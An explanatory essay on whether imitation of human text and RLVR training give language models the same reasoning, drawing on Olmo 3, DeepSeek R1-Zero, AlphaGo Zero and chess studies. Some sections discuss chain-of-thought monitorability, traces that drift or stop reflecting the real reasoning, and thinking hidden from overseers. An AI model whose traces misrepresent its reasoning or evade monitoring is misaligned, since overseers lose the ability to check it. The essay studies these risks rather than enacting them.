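# Whether imitating human text and optimising for solved problems give language models the same kind of reasoning

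## The two kinds of training and what "the same reasoning" can mean

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer one, a comma, or the indent at the start of a line of code. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers.

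Developers train language models in two ways. First they have the model predict existing text, most of it written by people. Later they give it problems, let it write its own attempts, and make the attempts that reached a right answer more likely. According to one popular argument, copying people should give a model something like human reasoning, while rewarding right answers should favour whatever works, whether or not people can read it. That is reasonable to suspect, but "the same reasoning" can mean several things, and a model's reasoning can be the same in one sense and different in another.

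### Imitating text

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer gathers a very large body of text, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and each update makes the actual next token a little more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet very good at doing what a user asks.

Outsiders can only guess at what most models were trained on, but the developers of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76% of it, academic PDFs nearly 14%, and code from GitHub, where programmers share their work, 6.9%. The code amounts to about 409 billion tokens, written mostly by people.

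"Trained on code" can mean that the model learned to predict programs that people wrote, or that the model wrote programs and a computer ran them to see if they worked. Evidence about one kind of training doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

After pretraining, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same update to fewer, more carefully chosen examples, often worked solutions. Pretraining and SFT are both imitation learning, since they raise the probability of text that somebody supplies.

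One standard programming exercise that can be used in both kinds of training is to find the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list of numbers. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the answer is 5, from the stretch 4, −1, 2. Suppose a person has posted a solution online and explained it. They go through the list keeping a running total and remember the highest total so far. If the running total drops below zero, it can only reduce the sums that follow, so they discard it and start again at the next number. After the explanation, the post has ten lines of code and the words "hope this helps".

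In imitation, every token of that post is a target. Training raises the probability the model gives to "zero" after "if the total drops below", and does the same for the reason the person gave, the brackets in the code, the friendly sign-off and any typo. People expect imitation to carry human reasoning across because the explanation is one of the targets. But nobody runs the code, so if the person who posted it made a mistake, the model learns to predict the mistake.

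The text used in this procedure doesn't have to be written by humans, though. To teach Olmo 3 to reason at length, Ettinger and colleagues used reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. For one set of Python problems, they had QwQ-32B write up to 16 solutions to each problem and kept the ones that passed tests written by another model, GPT-4.1. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, the researcher Nathan Lambert uses "distillation" to mean SFT on the output of a model that has already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning.

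Olmo 3 was trained on machine-written reasoning traces even before SFT. They make up more than 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining, a short stage between pretraining and the later steps. Other recent base models may also have been trained on such traces, which is worth checking before treating one as trained only on human writing.

### Rewarding attempts that work

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems and a program that can judge answers, but no example solutions. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name, describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, updating the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. For mathematics, the judging program can compare the final answer with a known one, and for code, it runs the model's program against tests. Often the reward is 1 if every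 test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Both are outcome rewards, which depend only on the result and not on the steps that led to it.

In the list example, the tests might check that the seven numbers above give 5 and that a list of only negative numbers, −3, −1, −2, gives −1. The model writes eight attempts, each with a reasoning trace followed by a program, and three of the programs pass.

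In one of the three, the model explains the running total much as the person did. In another, it adds up every possible stretch, 28 for the seven-number list, which is clumsy but correct, and the trace switches between English and Chinese. In the last, it claims that the best stretch must begin with a positive number. That is false for the all-negative list, but the program happens to be correct. Training makes all the tokens in these three attempts more likely, including the Chinese and the false sentence.

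The other five fail. Four of them explain the running total correctly, but their programs start the record at zero, so they return 0 for the all-negative list. The fifth is missing a bracket. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in all five, including those in the good explanations.

The strength of the push depends on the rest of the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With three passes in eight, the average is 0.375, each passing attempt scores about +1.29, and each failing one about −0.77. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score (*Balanced Aggregation*, 2026). If only one attempt had passed, it would have scored about +2.65,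 so a strange trace that happens to solve a hard problem gets an especially large push. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group has no effect, so some developers discard such groups, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 5*.

Many versions also add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty limits how far training moves the model from the copy. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out for Olmo 3 to allow larger changes.

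The contrast between the two kinds of training is easy to overstate, because the model samples its eight attempts from its own probabilities, which at the start of RLVR come from imitation. Early traces read like human text because the model learned from human text (or from other models' traces). Reinforcement learning then adjusts those probabilities step by step. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the other stages up to the base model took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The reinforcement learning used roughly 105,000 prompts, of which some 23,000 were coding problems. This is a small amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, although the model wrote several attempts per prompt, each up to 32,000 tokens long.

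### Four questions inside one phrase

The question of whether a model still reasons the same way after RLVR might be about its strategies, meaning the methods it uses to solve problems. If the base model found the running-total method in five attempts out of a hundred and the trained model finds it in ninety, training has made an existing strategy more frequent, which is called sharpening. If the trained model uses a method that the base model never produces, the change is not sharpening.

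A common tool for telling these apart is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. With three of eight attempts passing on the list problem, a single attempt drawn at random is correct 37.5% of the time, and a random pair includes at least one correct attempt about 64% of the time. If a base model solves a problem after enough tries, it could already produce a solution without further training. But pass@k counts only correct answers, so it can't distinguish the running total from the 28 sums.

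Or they might be asking about legibility, which is how well a reader other than the model can follow the trace. A model can keep the same strategy while its traces become less legible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, without SFT first. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Such a trace can use exactly the same algebra as a textbook, but someone who reads only English still won't be able to follow it. Language drift is the movement of a model's wording, or of what its words mean, away from ordinary human usage, and it can happen with or without a change of method.

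Legibility also depends on who is reading, because a trace can read smoothly but skip a step that only a strong reader could fill in. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier researchers defined legibility inconsistently. Some asked whether a weak checker could catch bad answers, while others asked whether a person could follow the text, and used an AI judge in place of the person.

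Causal importance, the degree to which the answer depends on the trace's content, is a further property that plain English doesn't guarantee. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's trace on a competition geometry problem, had the model finish the solution many times from each point in the trace, and counted how often it reached its original answer. One remark in the trace raises the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and a similar-looking one raises the possibility that the error is in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. GRPO with an outcome reward would have given both remarks equal credit.

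Sometimes most of a trace has little effect on the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the answer still depended on the missing part. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, and this causal importance fell during RLVR on 19 of them. The puzzles were chosen for a model of that size, and it could learn many of them without writing any reasoning, so the count won't carry over directly to harder work. The result still shows that a model can get better at a task while its written steps matter less.

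A trace can also be essential to the model's answer without explaining it. For the list problem, a trace might consist only of the running totals, "3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1, 1". The model could take its answer from that row, but a reader who didn't already know the method couldn't tell how the numbers solve the problem.

In practice, reasoning that a model really uses also tends to be more legible. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training a model to make real use of its reasoning also raised an AI judge's legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correctness alone lowered them by 2.1. These changes are small for scores in the nineties, and a tendency for the two properties to change together is a poor reason to measure only one of them.

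The last of the four, resemblance to human reasoning, is the hardest to pin down. Suppose a model solves the list problem by writing out all 28 sums in clear English and picking the largest. Anybody can follow the trace, the answer depends on it, and the base model could easily have learned the method from code on GitHub. A patient person might do the same for seven numbers, but a list of a thousand has 500,500 stretches, which a program can handle easily and no person would work through by hand. The model would meet the criteria of strategy, legibility and causal importance, but its reasoning would still be unlike a person's.

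Human-sounding wording doesn't settle the matter either. Partway through solving an equation, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It sounds like a person catching a mistake. R1-Zero's developers had skipped human worked solutions partly because they thought copying people would keep a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The exclamation isn't evidence either way on whether R1-Zero found any, because its base model had been trained on text in which many people say "wait", and it could have picked up the wording there.

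## The arguments for divergence and convergence, and the precedent of Go and chess

R1-Zero's developers hoped that reinforcement learning would find ways of reasoning that people don't use. The argument behind that hope, which is also behind many of the worries about this kind of training, has four steps:

1. Human text records human reasoning.
2. Training a model to predict that text therefore favours human-like steps.
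3. An outcome reward is indifferent to the steps, as long as the answer is right.
4. Enough optimisation for such a reward will therefore leave human reasoning behind.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone. A reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning steps doesn't hold a model to human methods, but it doesn't push the model away from them either, so divergence needs another cause. The wording might drift because nothing keeps it in place, which would make the traces odd even if the strategy stayed the same. Or there might be methods that work better than the human ones, in which case training could find some of them and make them more frequent. That could change the strategy even if the traces stayed in good English.

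### Who holds which part

The researchers who come closest to this argument each defend part of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is mostly about the legibility of reasoning traces. It points out that before reasoning models, nearly all the pressure in training came from data that people had written or judged. The pressure in outcome-based reinforcement learning does not come from such data, so it might stop favouring legible traces, especially if developers put far more computing power into this kind of training. The paper's concern that a monitor could no longer read the trace is a narrower claim than step 4.

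In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that imitation is useful for getting a model to solve some problems, but that the model should then learn only from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's. His example is that reinforcement learning trains models to solve mathematical word problems better than supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions does. This is some evidence that the best strategy for a model isn't the one in the human solution. But the two strategies could still be similar. The model might be using the same algebra in smaller steps, or checking its arithmetic more often.

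*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (2026), an April post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to making the whole argument. It supposes that a model trained on text by rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice learns something like a predictor for each. SFT on helpful answers then makes Bob and Alice more likely and Larry less likely, but doesn't remove Larry's predictor. Weak reinforcement learning might have a similar effect. Strong reinforcement learning, according to the post, favours whatever earns reward, whether or not it resembles anything the three would do. The post leaves open where the change would happen and how to measure it.

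The main evidence in the post is that traces can become less readable and less faithful under enough reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because R1-Zero could mix English and Chinese while doing ordinary algebra. A trace can also stay readable while the reasoning behind it changes. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a model that has good-sounding thoughts and is then trained heavily on very hard objectives. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks such a model can learn to bend those thoughts towards whatever reaches the goal. Its trace might still read like a conscientious person's.

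### Whether predicting human text teaches human reasoning

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives good reasons to question the first two steps of the argument, even though they sound obvious. He argues that predicting what an author will write is a different task from being the author, and often a harder one.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that has read only "8,633" and must predict "89" has to factor the number, which the author never did. A computer can easily multiply two primes of a few hundred digits, but the model would have no feasible way to factor the product.

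Mistakes have the same asymmetry, because a model that predicts a person's slip has to detect when that sort of person goes wrong, which the person doesn't have to do to make the slip. A writer might also spend an hour on a verse, but the model has to predict each word with one pass through its layers, so it can't be repeating the writer's hour of thought. And some text depends on things that nobody reasoned out, as the results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment went. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained this way ended up thinking as humans do.

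That conclusion is stronger than the examples support. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that it shows only that the training task is prediction, not what the trained model turns out to be. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point about people. They can also be described as predictors of what they will sense next, but that description tells us very little about how a person does algebra.

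Real models are also limited in what they can compute. Predicting text perfectly would require factoring huge numbers, but a model with a fixed number of layers will do badly at that regardless, and training will improve the predictions that are easiest to improve. Often the easiest way to predict a person's steps is to perform them. If a student always forgets to carry the one, a model can predict the student's wrong sums by adding without carrying. Random typos have no such shortcut and aren't worth much effort to predict.

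Copying steps seems most likely to work in written reasoning, because each step the model writes becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next. If it has learned from worked solutions that people first define the running total and then ask what happens when it goes negative, it can write those two steps in that order and reach the answer for the same reason a person would. What happens inside the network as it produces each word might still be nothing like what happens in a person's head.

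The trouble with step 1 is that people rarely publish their thinking. The person who posted the running-total solution may have tried two other ideas first, scribbled on paper, run the program, found a bug and fixed it. The post contains only the final explanation. Published proofs show even less of the process, since mathematicians usually cut the false starts altogether. Some text does preserve false starts, such as forum threads where people work on a problem together, but the human writing used to train a model will contain many more finished solutions than records of someone finding one.

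All this makes it more plausible that language models reason unlike people, but it weakens the contrast between pretraining and RLVR. If pretraining already gives a model its own ways of producing human-looking text, then the model departs from human reasoning before RLVR begins.

### Why the two might converge

There are two reasons to expect RLVR to leave a model reasoning much as before. The model starts with ways of reasoning inherited from human text, and RLVR works only on the model's own attempts, so it can't reward even a brilliant method that the model never tries. Training also tends to change the model rather little by several measures, although a small change in its weights could still greatly affect what it does.

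Korbak and colleagues make a more specific version of the inheritance argument. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves up through a stack of layers while the model computes each token. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the written text. Korbak and colleagues think pretraining gives the model a strong tendency, a "natural language prior", to use words roughly as people do, although nothing in the design stops it from giving them private meanings.

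The other reason is that problems have structure. Suppose the tests for the list problem include a list of a million numbers and a time limit of one second. A program that adds up every possible stretch fails, because there are about 500 billion of them. A program that keeps a running total passes, because it goes through the list only once. The reward still doesn't depend on the reasoning, but this problem has a limited number of fast solutions, and people have already found good ones. Here, optimising harder would make the model's method more like the expert human one.

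The effect of inheritance could fade as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because each round of training starts from a model a little further from the one that learned from people. The effect of structure would remain, since the list problem stays the same however long the training lasts.

But human methods depend on human limits as well as on the problems. People forget things, get bored and can hold only a few numbers in mind, and much of what they call good technique is a way of coping with that. A model that can write at great length and doesn't get bored needs such technique less. The more human reasoning in a subject comes from these limits rather than from the problems, the further reinforcement learning should depart from it. The proportion probably varies a great deal between subjects.

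### Whether today's abilities come mostly from imitation

In July 2026, alignment researchers debated a stronger version of the inheritance claim, which is that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. Its defenders accept that RLVR is important and that developers pay for it because it works, but think people talk about it so much that they overlook how much models could already do before RLVR.

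A rough calculation shows what they have in mind. Suppose a base model writes a correct 100-token program once in a thousand attempts, and RLVR raises that to 90%. The chance of success has gone up 900-fold, or nearly ten doublings. Now suppose a computer draws 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that it writes one particular correct program is 1 in 50,000¹⁰⁰. Getting from there to one in a thousand takes about 1,550 doublings, and imitation did all of them. (Many different programs would be correct, so the true number is lower, but it would still be far more than ten.)

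This measure counts every bracket and every correctly spelled word in imitation's favour. It gives no extra weight to knowing when to doubt a proof, which may take few doublings and matter far more. A similar objection in the debate was that facts take up most of the information in a model, but its general habits of reasoning and its goals could take up little of it and still be nearly everything that people care about.

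The defenders also point out that reinforcement learning conveys much less information per hour of computing than imitation does, and that developers still pay for expert-written reasoning to imitate. They also cite experiments suggesting that a base model already has the skills needed for a long solution, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption, and that RLVR mainly improves its choice of when to use them.

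Their most interesting argument is based on how readable the models' reasoning traces are. Imitating readable text produces readable traces, but an outcome reward does nothing to keep them readable. If reinforcement learning had produced most of the models' reasoning, the traces should have drifted far from readable text by now, perhaps into something like random tokens. The traces that developers have published can be strange, but a person can mostly follow them. On this argument, reinforcement learning can't have transformed these models yet.

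I̶t is easy to find gaps in this.

Developers sometimes train a trace directly, for instance to be shorter or to keep to a certain style. Korbak and colleagues note that training the final answers to please people can also affect the trace, since the same network produces both. Either kind of training could keep traces readable even if reinforcement learning changed much of the reasoning behind them. Some people argue that traces will stay readable because abilities come from imitation. That may be right, but without independent evidence for one of these claims, it would be circular to also use readable traces to prove that abilities come from imitation.

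The best objection from readers was that a model can think in unfamiliar ways and still write readable text. A mathematician with a new idea usually writes it down in old words, and the notes may give little sign of how the idea came about. A model's trace could likewise be in plain English but leave out important steps, use words in slightly different senses, or have little to do with the answer. The reply was that this is compatible with the original claim, which is only that RLVR can't have *totally* transformed a model whose traces people can still follow. I think that reply works, but the claim it defends is much weaker than the one about where most abilities come from.

 

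The inference also gets weaker as models do more of their thinking outside the trace. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra does more of its thinking where people can't read it, which makes it more capable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading traces is progressively diminishing. One cause is that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. This complicates the arguments on both sides, because imitating human text, which was supposed to produce readable, human-like steps, also produces reasoning that nobody can read.

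### The same network, with and without human games

Every language model has learned from people, so it is hard to tell which parts of its reasoning are inherited from them and which come from the structure of the problems. Board games allow a much cleaner comparison, because researchers can train one Go program on human games alone and another from the rules alone.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At first the network's numbers are random. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then shifts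 the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured, and its estimate towards the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. They then tested both networks on games between professionals. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. Yet the self-play program played much better. It started far behind the human-trained program and overtook it within 24 hours. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

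Silver and colleagues suggest that self-play may have led to a qualitatively different strategy. Perhaps it did, but the 49% match with professionals' moves is at least as striking as the five-point gap. A typical Go position has a couple of hundred legal moves, so random choice would match the professional less than 1% of the time. The network picked the professional's move in about half of all positions without ever having seen a human game, and it can only have learned to do so from the structure of Go.

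More training didn't obviously make its play less like people's, either. A larger network that trained by self-play for 40 days was much stronger, yet it matched professional moves slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. Because the network's size and training time both changed, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

In its openings, AlphaGo Zero likewise discovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was common in human games, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It learned about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, only late in training and well after it had picked up more sophisticated ideas. Human beginners learn about ladders almost at once.

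### Human moves and human concepts in chess

A chess study found a similar result with far more human data. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) adapted the design of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, to predict human moves. They trained nine versions of their program, Maia, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million online games each. The best version matched 52.9% of human moves. Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero that learns by self-play, matched at most 46.0%, and Stockfish, a traditional engine built on search and hand-written rules, matched 41.1%.

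Imitation clearly produces more human-like moves, as intended, but Leela's moves also became more human-like as self-play made it stronger. The weakest version in the comparison matched human moves at most 26.3% of the time, and the strongest reached 46.0%. The strongest Leela also agreed with the Maia trained on 1900-rated club players in 63% of positions, but with the deepest-searching Stockfish, another strong engine, in only 47%. Maia and Leela share a network design, which may explain part of the difference.

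When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search through possible continuations before choosing a move, its accuracy at predicting people's moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search helps an engine find good moves, which people often don't play. Here, human choices reflect human limits more than the structure of the game.

Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so Tom McGrath and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's reasons inside its network. As The Decoder reported, they computed the values of human chess concepts for a set of positions and looked for corresponding patterns in the network's internal activity. They found many such patterns, although AlphaZero had learned without human games. It learned the value of the pieces first, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a burst and refined that knowledge over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

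Finding a concept inside a network shows that the information is there, but the network may use it differently from a person. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The network may be turning familiar ideas into unfamiliar ones as it chooses a move, or it may just be dropping information it no longer needs.

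Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether people could learn what AlphaZero had found. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that might represent concepts (a method also described in the published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They kept those that were new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42%, and 38 to 44%.

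This was a small experiment. The percentages are consistent with sets of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, so the smallest improvement would be a single extra puzzle, and practice alone may have helped. Even so, it is decent evidence that a method can be new to people and still learnable. It is unclear how much of AlphaZero's knowledge fits that description, because the researchers discarded the concepts that they couldn't teach to another network.

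### Why language models may not follow

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, without human games, so when it plays a professional's move, the resemblance must come from the game itself. A language model that solves an equation as a textbook would may simply have learned the method from the textbook, because it was trained on human text. The board games are therefore better evidence than anything a language model does that a problem's structure can lead to human-like methods. They are worse evidence about how much RLVR will change a model that already has thousands of human methods to choose from.

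AlphaGo Master is the closer parallel. It used the same reinforcement learning method as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play didn't limit it to human strength. But AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, perhaps because the human games left Master with habits that further training didn't remove. Master also used hand-designed features, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the human games may not be the cause.

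AlphaGo Zero also played far more games than Olmo 3 had problems to practise on, with 4.9 million in its three-day run and 29 million in its 40-day run. Its search supplied better move probabilities to learn from at every position, whereas an outcome reward gives only one score to a whole attempt. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, which much of what people want from a language model lacks.

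Finally, a Go program's games are useful evidence about whether two kinds of training lead to the same strategies, and some evidence about whether those strategies resemble human ones. But a Go program writes no reasoning trace, so the precedent offers no evidence about whether a language model's trace would become harder to read or stop affecting its answer.

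## What each training objective rewards and what it leaves free

A language model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and the two kinds of training treat that trace very differently. Let x be the prompt, z the trace and y the answer. Then p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes z given x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that it then answers y.

### The two formulas

Imitation starts from an example that already has a trace and an answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example, averaged over all the examples. For one example, it is

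−log p(z, y | x) = −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

The loss has a separate term for the trace. If the model gives the example's trace a probability of one in a thousand, that term is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model could therefore get every answer right and still have a very high loss, because it was very unlikely to write the example's trace. Pretraining applies the same loss to every token of a web page, even though web pages aren't divided into prompts, traces and answers.

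RLVR with an outcome reward maximises the chance of a correct answer. If y is now the correct answer, that chance is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all possible traces z

This formula contains no example trace, so a trace affects the score only through p(y | x, z), the chance that the right answer follows it. Suppose a clear trace and a garbled one each lead to the right answer 80% of the time. A model scores 0.8 whether it always writes the clear trace, always writes the garbled one, or writes each half the time. If the clear trace were an example to imitate, the trace term of the loss would be 0 for the first model, infinite for the second and about 0.69 for the third.

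Optimising for solved problems leaves the reasoning trace free because nobody supplies a trace to copy. The logarithm does not cause this difference from imitation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out an alternative to the usual objective, in which training maximises the logarithm of p(y | x). This is much closer to imitation in form, but the sum over traces is still inside the logarithm, so the trace is just as free as under the usual objective.

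The choice of algorithm doesn't make a pass-or-fail reward favour one way of reaching a correct answer over another. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what several common methods maximise under such a reward. If t is the model's success rate on a problem, the basic method REINFORCE maximises t itself. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct attempts, maximises something close to log t, and GRPO maximises something close to 2 arcsin √t. These functions give different weight to hard problems. At a success rate of 1%, a small improvement counts about ten times as much under GRPO as under REINFORCE, and a hundred times as much under log t. But they all rise with t, so each is highest when every answer is correct, whatever mixture of traces produces those answers.

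### What a KL penalty holds in place

Some developers add a KL penalty, which does restrict the traces. Let b be the probabilities of the reference copy, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ b)

where β sets the price of moving away from the copy. This problem has an exact solution:

p(z, y | x) = b(z, y | x) · exp(r / β) / Z(x)

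Here r is the reward for the attempt, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives the formula in a few lines in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The right-hand side is the target distribution, and its logarithm is log b + r/β − log Z(x). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence shows that the divergence from the model to the target equals −1/β times the training objective, plus log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the model. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means the model equals the target.

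With a pass-or-fail reward, the solution multiplies the reference copy's probability for each correct attempt by exp(1/β), leaves the probability of each wrong attempt unchanged, and then rescales them all to add up to one. The factor is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Because every correct attempt gets the same factor, the correct attempts keep their proportions to one another. If the reference copy writes correct solutions in plain English nine times as often as correct solutions that mix English and Chinese, the ideal trained model does too. The penalty preserves whatever habits the reference copy has when it gets things right, with no special protection for English or human reasoning.

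Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, a model could earn the maximum reward by writing one top-scoring text over and over. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the original model restricted to its correct answers. So even a tiny penalty selects one of the many mixtures of traces that earn full reward, a choice that the reward alone leaves open.

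*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that real training only approximates this solution. How much the penalty hurts performance also varies a lot. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the model's solutions scored 0.91 for variety before training and 0.93 after training with the strongest penalty, and it solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. With the same penalty, it solved only 21% of problems on another task, MathIR, within eight attempts. A rival method, which has the model rehearse varied correct solutions found earlier in training, reached 82%.

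Many developers have dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 train without one. When his own group tried a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. If the traces of models like these stay close to human text, the cause is usually something other than the penalty.

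### Three routes to the same answer

To see what an outcome reward does without a penalty, suppose a language model has three routes to an answer on problems like the list problem. It explains the running total in plain English in 60% of attempts, adds up every stretch in 30%, and writes a terse shorthand in the other 10%. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies each route's probability by its fixed success rate, then rescales the three probabilities to total 100%.

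| Route | Success rate | Share at start | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 50% | 60% | 53% | 26% | 2% |
| Every stretch | 60% | 30% | 32% | 27% | 5% |
| Shorthand | 90% | 10% | 16% | 46% | 94% |

The shorthand starts as the rarest route and is the most common by the fourth round. Overall success rises from 57% to about 88%. Training didn't add anything the model couldn't already write, but someone comparing its traces from before and after would think it had learned to reason differently.

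But the calculation has no term for readability, so training favours whichever route succeeds more often. If the success rates were swapped, with 90% for the plain explanation and 50% for the shorthand, the plain explanation would make up about 99% of attempts after ten rounds, and the same training would have made the traces easier to read.

A KL penalty would limit the shorthand's growth by an amount that depends on β. If training changes only how often the model takes each route, not how well it carries them out, each route's final share is proportional to its starting share times exp(success rate/β). The shorthand's final share is about 14% with β = 1 and about 79% with β = 0.1. So a weak penalty may do little to stop a strange route that works much better than the others.

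In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed the running product after every number, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to imitate this mixture. They answered correctly when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise they guessed and were right only half the time. If such a model then trains only on its correct attempts, and a share s of its attempts show the steps, that share becomes 2s/(1 + s) after one round. Starting from 25%, it rises to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84% over four rounds.

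When these models always chose the most probable next token, they skipped the steps and did no better than chance, even after imitating more than 12 million examples. A small amount of reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics problems. The reward depended on the answer (and, for Llama, on the format), but it favoured written-out steps because they made a correct answer more likely. In both cases, optimising for success made the traces more informative.

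Now suppose all three routes succeed equally often. Each share is multiplied by the same factor, so the shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10% on average. Chance can still shift them, since a route with a 10% share is missing from about 43% of groups of eight attempts, but these shifts don't systematically favour strange traces over ordinary ones.

Between equally good outcomes, however, ordinary gradient updates favour the one that is already more probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies an idealised model in which training adjusts a separate score for each outcome. The push on an outcome's score is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If two outcomes each have an advantage of 0.4, and their probabilities are 60% and 30%, the pushes are 0.24 and 0.12, so the more probable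 outcome's lead grows. But the push fades as failures become rare, because the advantage of a correct attempt falls to zero.

In one test, a model could reach several equally good places on a grid, and GRPO trained it to go almost always to the same one. If the same happens with routes to an answer, training would narrow a model's reasoning to whatever it did most at the start. For a language model, that is likely to be something it learned by imitation, so this bias would often make strange reasoning traces less likely.

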